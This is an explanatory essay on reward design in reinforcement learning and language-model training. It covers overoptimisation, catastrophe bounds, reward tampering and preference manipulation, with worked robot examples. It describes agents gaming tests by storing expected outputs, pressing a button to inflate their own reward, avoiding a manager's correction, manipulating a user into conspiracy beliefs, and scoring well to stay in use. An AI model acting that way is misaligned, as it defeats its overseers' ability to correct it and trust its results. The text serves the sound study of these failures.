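Even a well-chosen reward may not always reach the agent. A person who rates a robot's work goes home at night, and a sensor may cover only one room. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this by adding a monitor, a second process that determines whether the agent sees each reward. The monitor can have its own states, actions and penalties. The agent's goal includes all the rewards from the environment, even those it doesn't see.

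Suppose the robot sees its reward for waiting, but learns how many cans a search brought in only if it asks someone to count them, which reduces its reward by 0.2. If it never asks and records each missing reward as zero, it will wrongly conclude that searching earns nothing and always wait. Starting with a high battery, this policy has a value of 10 instead of 13.79.

A better method is to estimate the average reward for each state and action from the times the agent saw the reward, and to use that estimate when it doesn't see it. The robot can pay for counts while it is learning and stop once the estimates are good enough. Searching on a low battery gives a reward of either 2 or −3, so the average of 100 observed searches has a typical error of 0.25.

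This works only if the chance of seeing a reward doesn't depend on its size. If the counter jams whenever the robot brings in a large load, the estimate will be too low however many searches it includes. If the agent can never see the reward for some action, it can't learn from experience whether that action is excellent or terrible, so the designer has to decide how cautious the agent should be.

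### Three sources of reward for language models

For language models, developers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly used three sources of reward: models of human preference, automatic checkers and written rubrics.

A preference model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual assumption is that the probability of choosing answer A over answer B is

1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If people choose A over B 73% of the time, A's fitted reward is 1 higher than B's. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. The fitted difference is the same whether everyone slightly prefers A and sometimes chooses inconsistently, or 73% of people strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B.

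A checker can assign reward without judging quality, by comparing a final answer with the known one, running a program's tests or verifying a formal proof. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof system. A proof checker verifies every step of a proof, but tests cover only the cases somebody wrote down, so a program could earn full reward by storing the expected outputs for those cases without solving the problem.

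Rubrics are for tasks with no checkable answer, such as giving advice or writing an essay. A rubric is a list of criteria, and a second language model, the judge, scores each answer on each criterion. The training method combines the scores into a single number, usually with fixed weights. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed weights can favour polished answers that miss the point. Models quickly learn to satisfy easy criteria such as fluency, while they can still improve on harder ones.

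Huang and colleagues' method gives less weight to rubric criteria that the best current answers already come close to satisfying. It estimates how close they come as a fraction P, and multiplies each criterion's weight by roughly (1 − P)². Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria, the last of which is whether the answer does what the user asked. One answer scores 10, 10, 10 and 3, and another scores 8 on all four. With equal weights, the first answer ranks higher, by 33 to 32. If P is 0.9 for the first three criteria and 0.4 for the last, the multipliers are 0.01 and 0.36, and the second answer ranks higher, by 3.12 to 1.38.

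Huang and colleagues tested this on three models and six benchmarks. The better of two versions of their method beat the best fixed-weight method in all 18 comparisons, with average gains of 1.4 to 2.5 points. Most of these benchmarks also rely on AI judges, which may make the same errors as the training judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers, the gain was smaller, about one point, but it is harder to explain as a better fit to a judge's scoring biases.

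### When the score rises and quality falls

A learned reward is only an estimate of what people want, and training searches for answers that score highly on it. Some of those answers are good, but others score highly because the estimate is wrong.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model's score as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

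When they optimised by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the gain in true quality closely followed the formula

d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers had moved from the original model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. Quality peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance, the whole improvement is gone, although the score that the designer sees is higher than ever.

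Random errors alone don't explain such a fall in quality. Suppose the score is the sum of quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points above average in quality, and the other 2 points come from error. Stronger selection still improves quality, but only half as fast as it raises the score. For quality to fall, very large errors must be more common than in a normal distribution, or the optimisation must favour features that raise the score and lower the quality, such as confident claims that a rater can't check.

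Developers limit the damage by stopping early or by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. Both keep d small, but developers still need a measure of quality independent of the learned reward to locate the peak.

### How much would a designer have to specify?

Most errors in a reward have had mild consequences, and designers have usually been able to correct them. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that this changes when an agent is capable enough. They study objectives that depend only on the outcome, not on the actions that lead to it. In one of their examples, an agent maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded partly for keeping outages rare. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely.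 A designer could forbid this trick, but there may be too many others to list.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two levels of performance. V₀ is the best expected result from a policy chosen without knowing the environment or the designer's wishes. An example is an untrained robot that falls over, which is useless but harmless. V̄ is the expected result when a highly capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes. They expect V̄ to be far below V₀, because such an agent would rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose. They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two levels.

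Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the designer's wishes that a reward must contain to keep performance at or above V†. Its main assumptions are:

- The designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about the environment.
- The agent knows the environment and maximises the reward exactly.
- The true values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other.
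- The true values are also independent of what is achievable in the environment.

The number of bits is then at least

(1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true result when the agent maximises an unrelated reward, and D(x‖y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1−x) log₂((1−x)/(1−y)) measures how far apart two probabilities are. The greatest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one chosen outcome, averaged over the possible environments, is p. If p is small, any one outcome the designer chooses will probably be unachievable, so the designer has to specify a reward that accepts roughly 1/p outcomes before one of them is likely to be achievable.

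Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. The formula gives totals that large only under extreme conditions. With V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01 and p equal to one in a billion, D is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is small compared with the data used to train a language model. For D to reach a terabyte, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be about 2^(−16 trillion).

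The independence assumption matters even more, because people can judge whole classes of outcomes at once, such as all those in which the grid keeps running safely. A second theorem allows for this by grouping outcomes of equal value, so that p becomes the chance of reaching the most accessible group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p may stay tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable in the same environments. But if a capable agent could keep the grid running safely in almost any environment, p would be close to 1 for that group and the bound would be only a few bits. The theorem therefore describes the danger precisely but doesn't show that real objectives meet its conditions.

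A third result concerns weaker optimisation, in which the agent maximises the reward minus a penalty for departing from the harmless uninformed policies. If some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others, then for any positive amount of information, some combination of reward and penalty strength gives a better expected result than V₀. This supports the common practice of keeping language models close to their starting point, but it doesn't specify which penalty to use. Marklund and colleagues also note that current systems typically stop learning before deployment and don't explicitly maximise an objective in use. They leave open whether such systems are safe.

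### Rewards from the environment, adjusted by users

Marklund and colleagues suggest learning people's preferences during operation as one possible remedy, since a designer then doesn't have to get everything right in advance. Silver and Sutton had proposed such a system in 2025, mainly because they object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an agent's proposal before anyone has seen its consequences. An agent trained on such ratings can't discover strategies that the expert underrates.

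In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards, which come from measured consequences of the agent's actions. A health assistant could be rewarded according to a person's heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor according to exam results. Human reports can also be grounded. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, while an expert who reads the recipe can only predict it.

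A single measurement is rarely what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that combines many measurements into one reward according to the user's goal. The agent maximises the current reward, while feedback about the user's satisfaction gradually changes how the network combines the measurements. Silver and Sutton hope a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of autonomous learning, and they present the idea as a sketch of one possible approach. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's account of Silver's company, the company is pursuing this "era of experience" with agents that learn without any human data.

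The theory can still apply when the reward changes, because the state can include the feedback so far, just as it could include the changing payment for waiting. But the agent then also has a reason to take into account what feedback it will receive.

AI safety researchers object, more fundamentally, that adjusting the reward helps only if some of the available settings are safe to maximise. Otherwise, each correction removes one extreme and makes another attractive. Suppose a health assistant's reward is the user's daily steps in thousands plus the hours of sleep. A plan with 15,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep scores 20, and a sensible one with 8,000 steps and 8 hours scores 16. The exhausted user complains, and the system raises the weight on sleep to 4. The sensible plan now beats the first by 40 to 35, but a plan with 1,000 steps and 12 hours of sleep scores 49.

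A richer reward function could penalise both extremes. For an assistant that only gives advice, a few rounds of complaints might be enough, because the user can ignore a bad plan and the system can learn from the mistake. That protection weakens as the agent becomes able to act on its own, since some mistakes can't be undone. A capable planner may also foresee that a complaint would change its reward, and it could then get more reward by preventing the complaint than by improving the plan.

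## When the agent can influence its own reward

A reward defines the task only as long as the agent can't rewrite it, however well it captures what the designer wants. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as external to the agent because it defines the task the agent faces, and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The agent may still know exactly how its reward works, since the boundary between agent and environment marks only the limit of its control.

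This is a rule for building models, and it doesn't stop an actual machine from influencing its own reward. Something physical has to compute the reward, such as a counter in the robot's bin, a program on a nearby computer or a person typing in scores, and the robot's actions may affect any of these.

Yoav Goldberg and Hadi Vafaii object to modelling the reward as part of the environment, as does the essay *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* The objection has some force in the robot's office, which contains cans and people but no numbers. A can is worth a point only to something that evaluates it, and in an animal the evaluation happens inside the body. But even if the reward is modelled as part of the agent, some part of it has to stay outside the agent's control. A robot that could assign any reward to anything could give every action the same high reward, and all policies would then be equally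 good.

### A button that raises the payment for waiting

Suppose the can-collecting robot's base has a button that the robot can press when its battery is low. Pressing the button gives a reward of 0 and a full battery, just like recharging. It also permanently raises the reward for waiting from 1 to 5, although waiting still brings in only one can.

As with the alternating payment, adding the current payment to the state makes this an ordinary MDP. After pressing the button, the robot does best to wait forever. With γ = 0.9, pressing on a low battery is therefore worth

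0 + 0.9 × 5/(1 − 0.9) = 45

compared with 12.41 for the best policy that leaves the button alone. Policy iteration would find the button and use it. The robot would even value a low battery above a full one (45 against 40.45), because it has to run the battery down before it can press.

The office manager, who wants cans, gets much less out of this. A robot that presses the button and then waits forever collects one can per step from the second step on, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot could judge its plans by that standard too. Let rₜ be the reward function in force at step t. The robot can maximise the rewards as it will receive them,

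r₀(S₀,A₀) + γ r₁(S₁,A₁) + γ² r₂(S₂,A₂) + …

or it can judge the whole future by the reward function in force now:

r₀(S₀,A₀) + γ r₀(S₁,A₁) + γ² r₀(S₂,A₂) + …

A robot that uses the first sum presses the button, while one that uses the second doesn't if it expects to wait once the payment has gone up. Both sums are well-defined objectives, and the formalism doesn't favour either. When the payment for waiting changed for outside reasons, the robot's policy had no effect on which reward function applied.

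### Judging the future by the present reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study the second objective as a safeguard in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They credit the idea to Schmidhuber, who needed it for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. The objective does not specify what the robot expects itself to do after its reward function changes.

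| How the robot evaluates pressing | Value of pressing | Value of recharging | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| by the rewards it will receive | 45 | 12.41 | press |
| by the present reward, expecting to wait afterwards | 9 | 12.41 | recharge |
| by the present reward, assuming it will keep collecting cans | 12.41 | 12.41 | either |

In the last row, the robot ignores how the button affects its later behaviour. A full battery is then worth 13.79 however the robot got it, so pressing and recharging tie. A reward of even 0.01 for pressing would break the tie, and the robot would press, then wait forever. The manager would then get 9 instead of 12.41.

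This indifference helps when the manager wants to change the reward. Suppose the manager decides that quiet matters more than cans, and plans to raise the reward for waiting to 5 the next time the robot recharges. A robot that foresees how its behaviour will change values recharging at 9 and waiting on a low battery at 10, so it never returns to its base. A robot that ignores the change values recharging at 12.41 and waiting at 12.17, so it recharges and receives the new reward function.

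The manager's correction and the button have exactly the same effect on the battery and the payment, so you can't tell from the transition table which of them is tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering using conditions that the user assumes will hold, such as nobody altering the reward program without permission. A standard MDP doesn't include these conditions.

A grid containing rocks and diamonds illustrates the designs. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain squares directly changes the reward for rocks or diamonds. An agent that maximises the reward it receives makes both rewarding and collects everything. An agent that judges by its current reward function and foresees its later behaviour avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores changes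 to its reward function neither seeks nor avoids the user or the squares, and eventually gathers diamonds.

According to Everitt and colleagues, earlier analyses suggest that some versions of Sarsa take later changes in the agent's behaviour into account and that Q-learning ignores them. This fits the two update rules, since only Sarsa's depends on the action the agent will actually take next.

The guarantees also assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can inspect the reward function, the agent may gain by changing it, for instance to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

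### Treating the reward as evidence

In another design, the reward the designer intends is fixed but unknown to the agent. The user's words and actions are evidence about that reward, and the agent can't gain by changing the evidence because doing so doesn't change the reward. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, such an agent goes to a trustworthy user as soon as possible to find out what to collect.

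*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) defines two properties that make this requirement precise. A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't steer it towards a reward function that is easier to maximise. It is uninfluenceable if it works by learning facts about the environment. Suppose the robot thinks the correct payment for waiting is equally likely to be 1 or 5, and a memo in a drawer gives the correct value. Reading the memo may move the robot's estimate up or down, but the average over both cases stays at 3. If the robot could instead choose which of two managers to ask, and knew that one would answer 5, it could raise its estimate to 5 by asking that manager. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, and the converse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough.

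The agent needs a model of how the evidence relates to the intended reward. It never observes that reward, so it can't learn the model from experience, and the designer has to supply it. If the model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. An agent seeking more information might also get it by unacceptable means, such as forcing the user to answer questions.

Alternatively, the agent can maximise the reward function that it predicts would have resulted if it had followed some harmless policy. In the grid, that policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the reward to favour diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. However, it might ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case.

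None of these designs stops an agent from manipulating the sensor readings that feed the reward function. The robot could leave its reward rule alone and repeatedly show the counter the same can. It would have a reason not to spoil the counter if that were also its only way of finding cans, but it has no such reason when the counter is separate. Everitt and colleagues discuss basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on raw readings. A robot that knows it has shown the counter one can ten times still believes that it holds one can. The approach works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the beliefs track what the designer cares about.

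A false reading can also arise without deception. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives each state a true reward and an observed one, which may differ. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum. In another, a program trained on a boat-racing game went in circles hitting the same targets and lost every race.

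Taking many readings doesn't solve this, because the shower gives the same wrong number every time. If nothing limits how the readings can go wrong, no agent can do well in general. The proof assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. It pairs each environment with a mirror image, where each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the errors change so that the agent sees exactly the same readings. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, so if its true rewards over t steps add up to g in the original, they add up to t − g in the mirror image.

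Let M and m be the highest and lowest possible totals in the original, where the agent's total g falls short of the best by M − g. In the mirror image, the best total is t − m and the agent gets t − g, so its shortfall is g − m. The two shortfalls add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. Every agent's worst-case shortfall is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

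An agent can still do badly under milder conditions, where it can go to any state and stay there, at most two states have false reward readings, and high rewards are common. Everitt and colleagues construct problems of this kind with n risky states in which the average loss per step can be as high as 1 − 1/n, or 0.99 when n is 100. This applies even to an agent that tries to maximise the true reward and treats the readings only as evidence. After seeing all the readings, it settles in the state that looks best, but it can't tell from its observations whether that state's reading is false.

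This difficulty arises because the agent learns about the shower's reward only in the shower. If it can also learn about each state's reward from other states, for example through a supervisor's evaluations or stories, it can compare the reports. If the agent receives false reports in at most q states, it can rely on a majority vote when it can hear about each state from more than 2q states. For q = 1, three are enough. Under these conditions, the agent learns the true reward function in finite expected time and its average loss per step goes to zero. The result doesn't cover a supervisor who misjudges the shower, because the agent would hear the same mistake everywhere.

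A cruder protection is to choose at random among the states that look good. If 100 states appear to have high rewards and one of those readings is false, an agent choosing at random picks that state 1% of the time, whereas an agent that always chooses the highest reading may pick it every time.

### When the reward function belongs to a person

In the cases so far, there was a correct reward, and the agent had access to a distorted version of it. If the reward represents a person's preferences and the agent can change those preferences, there may be no agreed correct reward to recover. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP to this case. The person has a cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. The agent's actions can change the person's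 cognitive state.

In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing one at −100 and being left alone at 10. After seeing one, he believes in them and rates seeing another at 100. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing gives 30. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, which he would object to beforehand but approve of afterwards.

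In another example with the same numbers, Diana is tired and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but she is glad of the nudges once she has exercised. Many people would approve of this influence but disapprove of the influence in Bob's case. Since the two problems are mathematically identical, no rule based only on the mathematics can treat them differently. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model may leave out whatever makes the difference, such as whether the person was deceived, but they doubt that designers could record everything relevant in practice.

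Adding the person's cognitive state to the state of the MDP doesn't determine which ratings should count. But once someone chooses an objective for whole runs, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP. The proof includes the history in the state and gives the value of the run as a reward at the end. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each. The middle column below shows each objective applied to the robot with a low battery and a button, over a long run of fixed length with γ = 0.9.

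| Reward function that counts | What the robot does | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| the one in force at each step | presses | rewards influence that makes the person easier to satisfy |
| the one in force at the end | waits, then presses just before the end | ignores all earlier objections to the influence |
| the initial one | presses or recharges, a tie | can lock in old preferences or leave the later person miserable |
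| the one that would have been in force without the agent | presses or recharges, a tie | gives up on improving preferences and can still cause harmful influence |
| the one in force at each step, with influence forbidden | recharges | often allows little except inaction |
| the current one, for the next step only | waits | can still favour influence that pays at once, and limits ability |
| one that somebody picks as correct | depends on the pick | requires a value judgement |
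| all of them, each rating the plan at least as high as inaction | waits | often allows only inaction |

The last objective, one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals, also picks a plan that no other permitted plan improves on. For the robot, inaction means waiting. If the reward for waiting is 5, always waiting has a value of about 50, while recharging and collecting cans has a value of 12.41. The robot therefore can't even collect cans in the ordinary way, just because a button exists that could change how somebody values waiting.

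An agent that uses the initial reward function can still have a reason to influence the person, even though later changes to that function don't count. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it, even though he now rates every step at −10.

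Planning over shorter periods removes some of an agent's reasons to influence its reward and adds others. The robot has no reason to press the button if γ is below 0.2, because the higher rewards then come too late to make up for the step without reward. With γ that low, however, it also never recharges. Shorter planning makes clickbait more attractive, because clickbait raises a user's ratings immediately and lowers them later. A system that plans only one step ahead therefore chooses it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

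These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues point out that people help one another acceptably without a settled theory of changing preferences, and they hope that AI assistants can too.

### Would a trained agent press the button?

The values of 45 and 9 describe agents that maximise an objective exactly. Since 2022, AI safety researchers have debated whether training on a reward produces an agent that pursues the reward. One side holds that it generally doesn't, at least with policy gradient methods. In REINFORCE, the reward determines how strongly an update favours the actions the agent has just taken, so a robot that has never pressed the button gets no update towards pressing it, however large the reward would be. Q-learning is certain to discover the value of 45 only if the robot keeps trying every action, and an agent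 in the real world can't safely try everything.

On this view, training on cans builds habits and aims that concern cans. A robot with such aims that understood the button would refuse to press it, because it would foresee that pressing it would lead it to wait instead of searching. This is the calculation that gave 9. Selecting agents for high reward doesn't refute the argument, because selection also favours whatever goes along with reward in training. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, agents that seek red objects score as well as agents that seek reward.

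Critics reply that the answer depends on the algorithm. Some agents plan by searching for actions with high predicted reward, and those agents plainly aim at reward. Even for policy gradients, one accidental press could matter. If the robot trains in repeated runs and the button resets each time, a return of 45 raises the probability of pressing much more than a return of 12.41 raises the probability of recharging. Language models have also read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so reasoning about how to score well can occur early in training, and updates can strengthen it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a natural candidate for the goal a model learns, because it is simple and requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning.

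Part of the disagreement is about what reward is for. In slides on natural agency, de Font Reaulx distinguishes two things reward is expected to do: provide a learning signal and be what the agent tries to achieve. The first doesn't imply the second, because policy gradient updates can raise the expected return whether or not the policy contains any representation of reward.

High scores in training don't establish whether an AI is pursuing reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that an AI might pursue reward, follow a collection of learned habits or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal, and that training would favour its behaviour in each case. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that an AI with a long-term goal might score well in order to remain in use and gain influence later.

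To identify an agent's aim, researchers therefore need situations in which the possible aims lead to different actions. OpenAI gives the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, and researchers could discover this only by moving the coin. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as pursuing what the grader rewards rather than what the designers intended, and has developed a way to measure it in language models.

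In 2024 Anthropic reported that a language model had modified its own reward function in a small fraction of 1% of test runs. A model might do this because it pursues reward itself or because it has learned a general habit of cutting corners, so the act alone doesn't show the motive. The robot's button gives slightly better evidence, because a robot that pursues reward presses it and one that pursues cans recharges instead. But a robot with some other long-term goal might also recharge if it expected to be switched off for pressing the button.
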